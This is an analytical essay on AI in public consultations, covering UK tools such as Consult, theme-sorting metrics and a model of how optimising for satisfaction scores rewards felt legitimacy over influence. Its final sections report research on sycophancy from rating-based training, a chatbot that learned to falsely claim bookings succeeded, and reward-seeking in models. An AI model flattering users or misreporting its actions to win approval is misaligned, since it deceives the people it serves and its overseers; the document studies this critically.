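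In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane and colleagues warned against participation-washing and distinguished participation as work, as consultation and as justice. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) gives examples. Participation is work when a company trains a model on people's data without consent or pay. A one-off focus group is consultation. Justice requires a lasting relationship in which communities help decide whether and how to build a system. An AI-run consultation can also be participation as work, since a city could use 1,000 interviews to improve its interviewing software even if it ignored everything residents said about buses.

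In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane, Isaac and colleagues ask who mainly benefits from participation and warn that organizations may co-opt it or confuse it with other activities. Corsi, Melis and colleagues highlight two of that paper's distinctions in a 2025 workshop paper, *From inclusion to illusion*. The first is between inclusion and participation, since a person can belong to a group without taking an active part in it. The second is between three aims of participation, which are to make an algorithm perform better, to improve a process, and to let people explore a problem together. A project that aims only to make an algorithm perform better can succeed completely even if its participants decide nothing.

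*Participatory AI* (2025) reports that Corbett and colleagues applied Arnstein's ladder to research on participatory AI in 2023 and found that most projects inform or consult people rather than share control with them. Mushkani's collection of 131 projects includes only those with a documented way for people to influence decisions, so it doesn't measure how common such projects are. Communities led 39 of the 131, and only six were public consultations. People took part in training the model in only 16 projects, but in 85 they took part in defining the problem, which settles much of what comes later.

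Critics still make this diagnosis. *The urban right to AI* (2026) places user surveys and one-off consultations in the tokenistic middle of the ladder. Pandey and Saxena try to explain why so little changes. In what they call the legibility trap, agencies have to record public engagement, and they fix the categories before anyone speaks. These categories cover attendance, coded feedback and compliance reports, but not the objections that would constrain an agency most, such as a demand not to use a system at all. On this view, more detailed record-keeping would filter out the same objections more efficiently.

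The explanation is plausible, but Pandey and Saxena rely on three American cases chosen to illustrate different versions of the trap, which can't establish that it is general. Their own material also complicates it. Detroit's opponents demanded that the city stop using facial recognition, and the council heard them and voted the other way. The problem there looks more like the opponents' lack of power than the lack of a category for their demand. Pandey and Saxena also recommend that agencies publish demands not to deploy a system, which assumes that an agency can add the missing category.

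Oakland, California, is a partial exception. Under a local ordinance, the city council can approve surveillance technology only after it has considered the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and found that the benefits outweigh the costs. But the commission consisted of nine volunteers without full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of failing to hand over documents the commission had requested.

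### Three governments ask about AI

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared consultations on AI policy in Australia, the United States and Colombia. They looked at how and when each government approached the public, what background material it supplied, whether it tried to reach a broad cross-section of people, who responded, and whether it gave evidence that it had used the responses. They then placed each country on a scale adapted from one that participation practitioners use. The scale runs from informing and consulting people, through acknowledging their comments and being responsive to them, to involving, collaborating with and empowering them.

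| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Discussion paper on responsible AI | AI models that anyone can download | Draft roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI |
| Open for comment | June 1 to August 4, 2023 | February 20 to March 27, 2024 | January 29 to February 6, 2024 |
| Submissions | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals (36% of published submissions) | Individuals (74%) | Academics (57.5%) |
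| What followed | An interim response linking concerns to measures | A report that mentioned the comments but not their effect | A final roadmap six days after closing |

All three governments informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, in Aaronson and Moreno's judgment, and none was responsive.

Colombia is the researchers' clearest case. The science ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the call for comments, and one respondent had trouble finding it. According to the final roadmap, the public improved it, but it kept the draft's structure and content and did not identify any changes. When the researchers asked, the ministry said that its technical team had carefully analyzed the comments and incorporated relevant ones. A team could do that with 73 responses in six days, but outsiders cannot verify that it did without a list of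 the changes and the reasons for them.

The US agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, more than most respondents tried to answer. A senior official at the agency later said it had "listened to concerns," but did not say which ones.

The verdict on Australia seems too harsh, since Aaronson and Moreno accept that public feedback influenced the government's creation of a temporary expert group to design safeguards for AI. The government also linked public concerns to particular measures, including this group, and responded to suggestions in named submissions, including those from the software company Salesforce and the Insurance Council of Australia. Aaronson and Moreno still withheld the "responsive" rating because they judged that none of the governments had really changed its policies in response to the comments. A reader of Arnstein might side with them, since an advisory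 group is a classic means of placation.

This study relies mainly on what each government published about its use of the comments, unlike studies that count adopted proposals. It is good evidence that governments report back badly, but weaker evidence for its subtitle's claim that policymakers "are not really listening." The US agency may have used comments without saying so, and the Australian government may have credited the public for a group it would have set up anyway.

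### Who is satisfied by an invitation

Detroit's organizers and New Haven's residents were hard to placate, but other people may be easier to satisfy. The best evidence comes from China, where the national legislature takes comments on draft laws through its website. Teets (2024) describes these comments as short messages that only the receiving officials can see. A large number of comments might catch a policymaker's attention, but commenters can't read or build on one another's arguments, and they have no power over the result.

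In a survey experiment reported in *Consultative Authoritarianism and Its Limits* (2017), Truex told randomly chosen Chinese internet users about these portals. They expressed more satisfaction with the regime than other respondents and felt that the government was more responsive. Respondents may be guarded when asked about their government, but random assignment should have spread guarded people evenly across the groups, so caution alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

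The portals had this effect only among less educated people who were excluded from politics. The group-value model suggests that an invitation may mean more to people who seldom receive one. Better-educated respondents may also have doubted that anybody reads the comments. If the same holds for a bus closure, the city would gain the most goodwill from the residents least able to fight it, and an average satisfaction score would not show this.

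Truex's respondents reacted to the existence of a channel, but people who use one can come away with a lower opinion of it. In *Participation Disenchants*, Bogs (2026) draws on survey data and online fieldwork in China and finds signs that participating online for the first time significantly lowers people's belief that they can influence politics that way. They see how the regime handles input and conclude that it is less responsive than they had thought. Bogs infers that authoritarian governments face a trade-off, because they learn more if more citizens take part, but those citizens then find the government's claims to listen less convincing.

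The two findings are compatible, because a consultation can impress people who only hear about it and disappoint those who respond. AI might reduce that disappointment. If some of it comes from getting no reply, a thoughtful personal reply could remove that part even when the comment has no effect on the decision. Neither Truex nor Bogs tested this.

### Why officials hold to their plans

The officials who run a consultation often can't grant what people ask for. Federal law gave elected city councils the final say over Model Cities plans, so no local administrator could hand full control to residents, even in Philadelphia, where a residents' organization had five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and could hold up plans until officials negotiated with it. Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the councils' role because they represent the community. Adam Walinsky replied that Bedford-Stuyvesant,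 a New York district of 450,000 people, had received no urban renewal money in that program's first 15 years. Moynihan's point holds for most consultations, since voters elect the council but not the 1,000 people who write in about a bus. But Walinsky's example shows why a district that keeps losing out under elected government would want another way to be heard.

Officials can also doubt that respondents represent anyone but themselves. Only three of the 73 responses in Colombia came from civil society organizations. In 1968, staff at the US housing department, which ran Model Cities, found that the residents involved were more typical of the upwardly mobile working class than of the unemployed, the young or the poorest. Officials are more willing to use public input when participants resemble the wider population, and this matters more to them than turnout. But unrepresentative respondents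 can still supply facts that staff can check, as the hospital workers did. A ministry that opens a consultation for nine days is also partly responsible for who responds.

The law can push consultation late in the process. Since 1946 the Administrative Procedure Act has required US federal agencies to publish proposed rules and give the public a chance to comment before final rules take effect. People can comment usefully only on a proposal with some detail. By the time an agency has written one, its staff have done the analysis and made most of the compromises, and every change means reopening some of that work. Late comments can still catch mistakes, but they are unlikely to change the basic choice. The duty also applies when officials expect to learn nothing, so some consultations happen only because the law requires them.

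### Deception, routine and incentive

An unchanged plan is therefore weak evidence of anyone's motives. Deception does happen. Arnstein reports that some mayors privately boasted of hiring militant Black leaders to muzzle them while destroying their credibility in their own community. Outsiders rarely hear such boasts, so they would usually need internal papers to prove the deception, as they would to prove that a concession was staged.

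Routine can produce the same result without dishonesty. A careful, sincere analyst who sorts submissions under headings from last year's template may still obscure the point about midnight shifts. The term "pseudo-voice" doesn't fit here, because the analyst intends to consider what people wrote. Pandey and Saxena's claim that the pattern doesn't depend on bad faith is most convincing in cases like this. Denver's planners had also meant well, and they corrected their mistake only because residents could tell them something they had not thought to ask.

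Officials may know that a consultation is thin and still have no incentive to improve it. The housing department required only that citizens have "clear and direct access to the decision-making process." Many mayors took this as permission to keep residents in an advisory role. Holding meetings satisfied the department without requiring the mayors to lie to anyone or give up any power.

The exceptions suggest how much incentives mattered. About 15 of the first 75 Model Cities came to share significant power with residents, and in all but one of them, angry residents brought this about. They threatened to oppose the cities' grants and sent delegations to Washington. In Philadelphia, a community spokesman threatened to organize a protest against the city's application unless residents got time to review it. They used the time to replace the weak advisory role it gave them with a strong agreement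 to share power, and the city submitted their text word for word.

Each cause needs a different remedy, such as redesigning a bad template or exposing dishonest officials who want residents kept quiet. A city can also unintentionally make matters worse by automating its existing procedure. Software that sorts submissions under last year's headings and reports the number of people interviewed would repeat the analyst's mistake on every submission, and fewer staff would read the originals, where they might notice it.

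## What AI does in a consultation and where public input gets lost

Consult is an AI tool that UK government departments use to sort written answers to consultations. The Incubator for AI, a software team inside the government, built it. More departments want the tool than the team can serve, and a July notice, the UK government's *Consult* (2026), invites them to join a waitlist before the full rollout planned for 2027.

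Consult handles only the middle of a consultation. If a city used AI for its whole bus consultation, the process would have seven stages, and the hospital workers' argument for the midnight buses could be lost at any of them before it reached the council.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What can vanish | What the consultee sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing questions | The draft plan and the city's aims | A questionnaire | Options the city didn't list | The questionnaire |
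| Interviewing | Typed or spoken answers | A transcript or summary | Points the interviewer doesn't pursue | A patient conversation, perhaps a summary to correct |
| Filtering | All 1,000 submissions | Those the city accepts as genuine | Real people whose texts look alike | A receipt at most |
| Finding themes | The accepted submissions | A short list of themes | Rare or very specific arguments | Nothing |
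| Assigning submissions to themes | Each submission and the list | Labels and counts | Any point without a label | Nothing |
| Summarizing | Labels, counts and some original text | A report for the council | Reasons and minority views | The report, if the city publishes it |
| Drafting replies | The submission, and perhaps the decision | A letter | Any link between the letter and the decision | The letter |

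Consultees see least of the middle stages, where the software and the officials who check it determine which arguments are named and counted.

### Why governments want it

The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Without AI, analysts usually read some of the responses to draw up a list of themes, and a trained team then marks which themes appear in each of the rest. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar tool that the department built with the Alan Turing Institute, a research center. The department's guidance for manual analysis recommends drawing up the list from 100 to 200 responses, and in large consultations analysts sometimes read only a sample. If only five of the city's 1,000 consultees made a particular point, a random sample of 100 would miss all five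 about 59% of the time.

Software can process all 1,000 and makes fewer slips. In an early test of Consult, two policy advisers sorted 1,200 answers between them and mishandled 29, for example by skipping an answer or putting a label in the wrong place. The software made no errors of this kind, according to *Consult*, the tool's official record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

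In 2025 the Independent Water Commission, which was reviewing the regulation of water companies in England and Wales, used Consult on its call for views. The tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. That is less than two seconds per response, so the checkers can have read only a fraction of them. The Independent Water Commission (2025) explains in its summary of the responses that policy experts did read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups one by one.

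So every submission can now be read, but often only by software. The UK government's May 2025 press release *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* announced that departments would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing each response. In DSIT's record, it was still an open question whether this satisfies the legal duty to consider responses. But for the five consultees with the unusual point, software that processes every submission is better than analysts who never open theirs.

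### Questions and interviews

A consultation can miss residents' arguments because of how its questions are written. If a city's questionnaire asks only whether residents support closing a bus route and how often they ride it, they have no obvious place to suggest keeping just the late buses. An AI system that drafts the questions from the city's plan will probably repeat the plan's options.

The format of the questions also affects which answers are counted. The water review asked 73 questions, and four campaigns sent in their own responses. Where a campaign had worded a question differently, the Commission often couldn't combine the answers with the rest. It also left 970 responses from the environmental group WildFish out of the main results, including the percentages readers see first, because they followed a single template that didn't match the questionnaire. The Commission described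 these responses in a separate section.

The framing still matters after people have answered. Consult first adds context to each question, typically from a summary of the consultation's aims. This helps the software handle jargon and abbreviations, but it also means the software interprets residents' answers in light of what the city wanted to know.

An AI interviewer can collect some of the detail a form would miss. A hospital worker who types "I need this bus" tells the city little, but an interviewer can ask when she travels and learn that her shift ends at midnight. That detail can help only if the city passes on the transcript or a summary that includes it.

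Some tools let people correct the software's interpretation. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026), a post on a blog for people who run consultations, describes a Dutch product called Dembrane. Participants talk in small groups and record themselves on their phones. The software transcribes the conversations and identifies themes while everyone is still in the room, so participants can challenge those themes. They can't correct how their words are used afterwards. Consultation Guru adds that understanding participants better doesn't make them more representative of the people a decision affects.

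### Filtering out fakes

Some input should be thrown away. In 2023 the UK's Department of Health and Social Care received almost 120,000 responses to a consultation on smoking and youth vaping. *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* (Bowthorpe, 2026) reports that the department classified 77% of the responses as fraudulent output from bots and excluded those from its analysis. Almost all of the bot responses opposed restrictions on vapes. Researchers quoted in the article believe this was the first large-scale automated interference in a formal public health consultation.

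If the department had kept the fake responses, they would have outnumbered the genuine ones by more than three to one. Officials look at which themes come up most, so fakes can distort their view of what people think, and they also make genuine arguments harder to find. Removing them therefore makes a decision more responsive to the people it affects.

Real people can look like bots. Suppose a union drafts a paragraph about night shifts, and 40 hospital workers paste it into the city's form from the hospital's network shortly after midnight. A filter that looks for repeated text, a shared network address and odd hours would flag all of them. Copied text is common in genuine consultations. Of the 50,114 responses to the water review, 48,345 came through the four campaigns, some as survey answers and some as templates.

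Better-written fake comments are also harder to catch. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of AI and public comments on US regulations, cites research showing that improvements in style and framing can get more comments past filters. A filter based only on the text may then block the hospital workers' comments and let a well-funded fake campaign through. The workers wouldn't find out, because filters don't normally send rejection notices.

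The Department for Transport's tool can flag irrelevant, incoherent or offensive responses. Officials can also set it to pick out personal experiences, concrete proposals or technical expertise. With that setting, similar software could alert someone to the 40 submissions.

### Finding the themes

To find themes, Consult first classifies each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal, then lists the topics in each batch of responses. It merges similar topics into a much shorter list and rewrites them in neutral language, so that the same theme can cover supporters and opponents. In a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the themes might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper."

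Every step shortens the text. The comment "My shift ends at midnight and there is no other way home" could become "late-night travel" in one batch and "accessibility" after merging. Both labels are accurate, but the council can't learn from either that it could close the daytime service and still get these people home.

Officials review the list of themes before Consult uses it. The first live trial was a Scottish Government consultation on regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, which drew about 2,000 responses. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes how policy staff read the proposed themes with three example responses for each, later ten. They could merge, split, add or reword themes, and once split a theme covering all legally protected characteristics into a separate theme for each. They found the work exhausting, partly because nobody could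 edit the themes after sign-off.

The final list of themes still had gaps. When reviewers later checked how Consult had sorted the responses, they used the label "Other", for points that no theme covered, 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. Some of the 793 were mistakes or general expressions of displeasure. The reviewers concluded that the software's original long list had contained most of the missing themes, so these were lost somewhere between that list and the version that officials approved. Human review can introduce omissions as well as catch them.

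The Department for Transport tested its theme-finding tool by having people and the tool identify themes separately, without seeing each other's work. The tool found 124 of the 165 themes that people had identified (75%), ranging from 57% to 85% for individual questions. Half of the tool's own themes matched none of the human ones. The test can't show whether people missed these points, people thought them minor, or the software made them up.

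The tool also produces a separate list of "golden insights," points that may matter to policy even if only a few people raise them. The midnight buses would belong there. Officials review this list too and can drop items, so whether a rare point stays on it depends on someone at the city recognizing its importance.

Different AI models can produce very different lists of themes from the same submissions. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food-aid benefits. All four were good at telling support from opposition, with average accuracy of 93% to 96%. But the average number of themes ranged from 137 to 237, depending on the model. The researchers measured overlap as the number of labels two lists share divided by the total number of distinct labels across the two. Average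 overlap was 0.03 between models, and only 0.13 when the same model received differently worded instructions. Some of the mismatch comes from wording, since "late buses" and "night service" would count as different labels.

When the researchers gave the models a fixed list of 17 categories drawn up by nutrition experts, the deepest disagreements disappeared. Najera and colleagues argue that the list hid these disagreements without resolving them, because a comment that makes several arguments still has to fit the available categories. In a smaller exercise with 40 comments, a human reader who saw the models' labels often gave an interpretation that none of the models had offered.

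### Assigning submissions, and what F1 measures

Once the list is final, Consult assigns each response to one or more themes. Evaluators compare its choices with a person's and report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the software's themes that the person agrees with. Recall is the share of the person's themes that the software found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

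F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a nurse writes that she finishes at midnight, can't afford a taxi and is afraid to walk home. A reviewer assigns her response to "late journeys," "cost" and "safety," while the software assigns it only to "late journeys" and "safety." Both of the software's themes match the reviewer's, so precision is 1. The software found two of the reviewer's three themes, so recall is 0.67. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.67 ÷ 1.67, or 0.8. Evaluators calculate F1 for each response and take the average.

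| Consultation | Consult compared with reviewers | Reviewers compared with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish Government, cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | Not measured (0.81 in an earlier evaluation) |
| Independent Water Commission | 0.79 and 0.82, for two groups | 0.74 |
| Department for Work and Pensions, disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The last row comes from the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers to 17 questions. The evaluation also found that Consult sorted answers from disabled and non-disabled people about equally well.

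On these figures, Consult agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, but the comparison makes it look somewhat better than it is. In the Scottish and benefits evaluations, reviewers saw Consult's labels and corrected them, so any label they left alone counted as agreement. Two reviewers who correct the same labels will also tend to differ more from each other than from the original labels. The Department for Transport's tool scored 0.75 when people worked without seeing its answers and 0.93 when they amended them. The two tests used different data, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the department accepts that seeing the software's answer first can bias reviewers.

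In its announcement about the water review, the government said Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. The F1 scores from the same review are a fairer test, because in this comparison Consult could match either group, while each group could match only the other.

Software can get a high or even perfect F1 score and still lose an important argument. If the city's final list has no theme for night shifts, the reviewer and the software may both assign all 40 hospital workers' submissions to "accessibility concerns." Because they agree, F1 for those submissions is 1. If the list does include night shifts, the software might get all 40 submissions wrong and sort the other 960 perfectly, and the average would still be 0.96.

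Evaluators also checked whether the software's mistakes changed the ranking of themes, and found little effect. The benefits evaluation left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers to a question, because small errors can move a rare theme many places and rare themes matter less to the overall picture. The 40 hospital workers make up 4% of the city's consultees, so their theme would have been below the cutoff. In the same evaluation, reviewers marked 4.5% of answers as "None of the above." The evaluators took this as reassurance that the list had missed no common theme, but it also means that about 3,200 answers made a relevant point that had no label.

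F1 measures agreement about sorting, not influence. Evaluators can calculate it before anyone makes a decision, and it stays the same whatever the decision is. Both cities in the bus example could use the same software and get the same score. An F1 score is therefore no evidence that Consult will make the public's voice more likely to influence policy, which DSIT's record lists as a benefit.

The Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* sets out revised proposals after the consultation. Anyone looking for the consultation's influence would have to start there. They could compare the revised proposals with those of December 2024 and look for the reasons behind each change. The F1 score of 0.76 doesn't measure whether ministers used the analysis.

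### Summaries for officials

Councillors rarely read 1,000 submissions, so they learn what people said mostly from the summary. The water review's published summary often gives the five most common themes for a question and the share of responses that mention each. For one question with 361 written answers, nationalisation came first with 19%, and regulation and accountability came fifth with 9%, so a point that 4% of people made wouldn't appear in the list.

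A language model can write a fuller summary, but it may still leave people out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, and had 18 models summarize them. The summaries tended to underrepresent minority positions, and the order of the opinions affected the result. To score the summaries, the researchers trained a small model on 3,600 judgments from people who had written down their own opinion and then rated a summary. On another 900 judgments, the small model's scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with the human ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. A correlation of 0.48 is still modest, so the study is better evidence of a general tendency than of how much any one summary leaves out.

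*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) raises a similar problem with debates, where a speaker's place in the summary can depend on when they spoke, regardless of what they said. In a city's consultation, submissions from the last week could count for more or less than those from the first. The Department for Transport's tool reduces the risk by shuffling responses and analyzing them several times before combining the results.

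A summary can keep people's positions but lose their reasons. *DOCKET* compared the claims in comments that language models wrote on US rules with those in comments from people. Procedural claims made up 60% of the models' claims and 16% of people's. Claims based on experience nearly disappeared, at 0.8% of the models' claims. Summarizing is a different task from writing comments, since the experience is already in the text. *DOCKET* nevertheless warns that a summarizer with the same leaning would give an agency the points a typical lawyer would have made, which the agency already knows. The hospital workers' evidence is a claim from experience, and it is valuable to the city because the planners didn't know it.

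Human summaries have the same weakness, and nobody has shown that officials working under a deadline would do better with the same 1,000 submissions. Software may even help officials notice what they have missed. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) suggests using models to question officials' interpretations and reveal possible biases. Earlier tools mostly grouped documents by topic, but *Traceable by Design* (2026) extracts the evidence itself from submissions on the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law.

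### Replies

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* says that, in policymaking, language models may currently be best at drafting, and that they can adapt the same content to different audiences. Consult has no contact with citizens, but a city could easily add software that writes to each of them.

The nurse might receive an accurate, kindly worded letter that mentions her midnight shift, the price of a taxi and her fear of walking home. The software could write it from her submission alone, without the council's reasons or even a decision. The letter can therefore include her full argument while the council's report mentions only "accessibility concerns."

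She can compare the letter with what she wrote, and they will match. She would need the report and the submissions behind it to discover that the council never saw her argument. After the water review, the minister Emma Hardy told Parliament that the Commission, not the government, should decide whether to publish the submissions it received (Parallel Parliament, *Independent Water Commission*, 2025).

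The city could instead have its software start from the record of the decision, find the passage on night shifts and explain it to her. If there is no such passage, the city would have to tell her honestly that the council didn't consider her point. She would probably like a letter like that less, so a city that trains or chooses its software on satisfaction scores would end up sending the other letter.

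## How training and selection can reward felt legitimacy over influence

When a city trains or selects its consultation software on satisfaction scores instead of responsiveness, the goal that matters, the scores become a proxy objective. Proxy objectives are common and often harmless, but this one causes trouble because the software usually has far more control over how people feel about a consultation than over what the council decides.

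### A model of the score

Let S be the average satisfaction score of the city's 1,000 consultees, on a scale from 0 to 100. It depends on V, how well heard people feel in their dealings with the software, and on D, how good they find the council's decision:

S = f(V, D)

Call the software's adjustable settings θ. In a model that a vendor trains, these are the billions of numbers that training alters. In one that nobody retrains, they are the wording of its instructions and letters. By the chain rule of calculus, a small change in the settings changes the score at the rate

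dS/dθ = (∂S/∂V × dV/dθ) + (∂S/∂D × dD/dθ)

The first term is the effect that runs through the conversation, and the second is the effect that runs through the decision. Suppose the software interviews people and writes to them but has no effect on what the council decides. Then dD/dθ is zero, the second term disappears, and only the conversation remains:

dS/dθ = ∂S/∂V × dV/dθ

The term that disappeared contained ∂S/∂D, which measures how much residents care about the decision. Even if they care ten times as much about the bus as about the interviewer's manner, anyone who adjusts the software to raise the score will end up improving its manner, because nothing else they can adjust affects the score.

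A real interviewer may have some effect on the decision. It can ask the nurse when she travels, and her answer may reach the planners. But the score may not reflect this effect. If the city surveys people the morning after their interviews, the council hasn't decided anything yet, so their answers can't reflect the decision. The interviewer's score will be the same whether or not it later helps save the late buses.

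Making people feel better heard is not bad in itself, and it sometimes brings in better evidence. Asking the nurse about her shift shows interest in her and also gives the planners the fact they are missing. But the score rewards only the show of interest, so a sympathetic remark that pleased her just as much would earn the same reward and take less of her time.

The 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley gives an idea of how far a conversation alone can raise such a score. Having a say raised the average fairness rating from 2.43 to as much as 3.70, even though D was the same for everyone.

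The experiment can't show how much of a real satisfaction score would come from the conversation, because every group got the same outcome. Going by Esaiasson and colleagues' results, the conversation may well affect the score less than the outcome does, but software with no influence over the decision can improve only the conversation.

The staged concession in the experiment may have worked by making students expect a harder goal. If so, D should stand for the decision compared with what people expected, and a conversation can change expectations. An interviewer that kept mentioning how many routes other cities had closed could make a single closure feel like a good result.

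### A budget of 100 hours

Now suppose the software can influence the decision, and the city's contractor has 100 hours to divide between improving the conversation and improving how the software handles evidence. Each hour spent on the conversation, for example on warmer wording, raises the average score by 0.2 points. Each hour spent on evidence, for example on picking out unusual claims and checking them against the timetable, raises the chance that the city keeps the late buses by half a percentage point.

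Keeping the late buses would raise the scores of the 40 hospital workers by 50 points each and leave the other 960 scores unchanged. That lifts the average by 40 × 50 ÷ 1,000 = 2 points. An hour on evidence is therefore worth 0.005 × 2 = 0.01 points, a twentieth of what an hour on the conversation is worth. With c hours on the conversation and e hours on evidence,

expected gain in S = 0.2c + 0.01e, where c + e = 100

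| Hours on conversation | Hours on evidence | Expected gain in score | Added chance of keeping the late buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 20 points | 0% |
| 50 | 50 | 10.5 points | 25% |
| 0 | 100 | 1 point | 50% |

A contractor whose pay depends on the score would spend all 100 hours on the conversation. Spending them on evidence would pay more only if keeping the late buses raised the average by more than 40 points. When 40 people out of 1,000 benefit, even a gain of 100 points each would raise the average by only 4 points.

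In practice, conversation work has diminishing returns. If the gain starts at 0.2 points an hour and halves every 20 hours, it falls to 0.01 after about 86 hours. The contractor would then spend the last 14 hours on evidence, for a 7% chance of saving the late buses. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance has a general cause. Better wording reaches every consultee, while a better decision may help only a few.

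A decision that mattered to more people would affect the score more, but the score still wouldn't reward responsiveness. Keeping the whole route might raise satisfaction by 50 points for each of the 600 objectors, or 30 points on average. An hour of work that raised the chance of this by half a percentage point would add an expected 0.15 points, compared with 0.2 for an hour of conversation work. If the contractor could achieve the same gain in slightly less time, lobbying the council to do what most people want would raise the score more than conversation work, even if the council gave in without weighing any submissions.

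### Three routes to the same result

Training on ratings is the most direct way to reward felt legitimacy over influence. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, a person or program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A vendor could use residents' ratings of their interviews as the score. If residents gave slightly better ratings when the interviewer assured them that the council would act on their point, training would make such assurances more common, even if nobody asked for them.

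A/B testing changes the model's instructions or its letters rather than the model itself. The city sends letter A to a random half of the consultees and letter B to the rest, keeps whichever scores better, and tests it against a new letter. This reliably shows which letter people prefer, but it leaves out the decision completely. Both halves get the same bus timetable, so D cancels when the city subtracts one score from the other. Suppose letter A thanks people for helping to shape the plan, while letter B admits that the council never considered night shifts. If A scores 71 and B scores 58, the 13-point difference comes from the letters alone.

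The same limit applies to tests that compare versions of the interviewer. Version B might ask better questions, and the council might keep the late buses because of the answers. But residents who talked to version A would get those buses too, so comparing the two groups wouldn't detect version B's effect on the decision.

In the third route, cities choose the vendor with the best satisfaction scores. These scores can depend on what each vendor's clients decided. A vendor whose clients mostly kept their bus routes will look better than one whose clients mostly closed them. A careful buyer would adjust for this, since vendors don't make those decisions. The adjustment makes the comparison fairer, but it also removes the only part of the score that could have rewarded a vendor for helping submissions reach the council.

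None of these routes requires anyone to intend to mislead residents. In the first two, someone sets out to raise the score, but choosing among vendors can have the same effect even if no vendor has trained or tested for satisfaction. One company's letters may be more flattering because an employee liked the phrasing. If cities buy from that company, sincerely believing they are choosing the tool most responsive to residents, and its rivals copy the letters, flattering letters become standard practice.

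But an official who later notices that the winning letter claims more than the record supports, and sends it anyway, is misleading people deliberately.

### Evidence from chatbots

Ratings have already pushed a widely used chatbot in this direction. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. The update added a new reward signal to training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

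In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The company gave the good numbers more weight than the testers' unease and released the update. It began withdrawing the update on April 28. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

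The case covers two of the three routes. OpenAI had not meant to build a flattering model. The case can't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings, because the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment.

OpenAI recognized the problem within days because the flattery was visible in the replies. A consultation lacks that safeguard, because even if the nurse notices that the letter she receives is gushing, she can't tell from it whether the council read her argument.

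*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an older experiment that trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. In one task, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed, which the users couldn't see. They tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned an error. During training, it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it acted as if it had never tried to book, or tried to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

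A consultation system without influence is in much the same position as that chatbot. It can't save the bus, but the nurse can't see that and won't enjoy hearing it. The system could use its own version of each of the chatbot's tactics. It could assure her that her evidence counted, keep asking friendly questions, or suggest that a shared taxi might suit her better anyway.

Williams and colleagues also varied how many users rewarded bad behavior. In a therapy-like task, most users preferred sound advice, but a minority, as small as 2%, gave the model good ratings when it encouraged harmful plans. The model learned to recognize this minority from hints about their character and gave nearly everyone else normal answers. If 2% of the city's 1,000 letters were misleading, an auditor who read 50 letters at random would miss all 20 misleading ones about 35% of the time.

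The obvious precautions worked poorly. When the researchers mixed safety examples into the training, the model behaved only a little better but scored higher on standard safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations helped more in some tasks but led to subtler manipulation in others.

The researchers chose tasks where they expected trouble, and none of the ratings came from real people. The experiment therefore shows that training on ratings can produce hidden deception, sometimes within a few rounds, but not how often this would happen with residents. The booking task is still the closest parallel to a consultation, because every user had the same blind spot and deception could earn good ratings even from users who weren't gullible.

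### Models that side with their grader

Researchers have more recently studied whether training makes models aim for their grader's approval for its own sake. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model aiming for approval behaves the same as one aiming to do the job, as long as the grader approves of good work.

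To separate the two, the researchers gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Both copies were then given a coding task in which they had to either keep an explicit promise or break it to finish the work.

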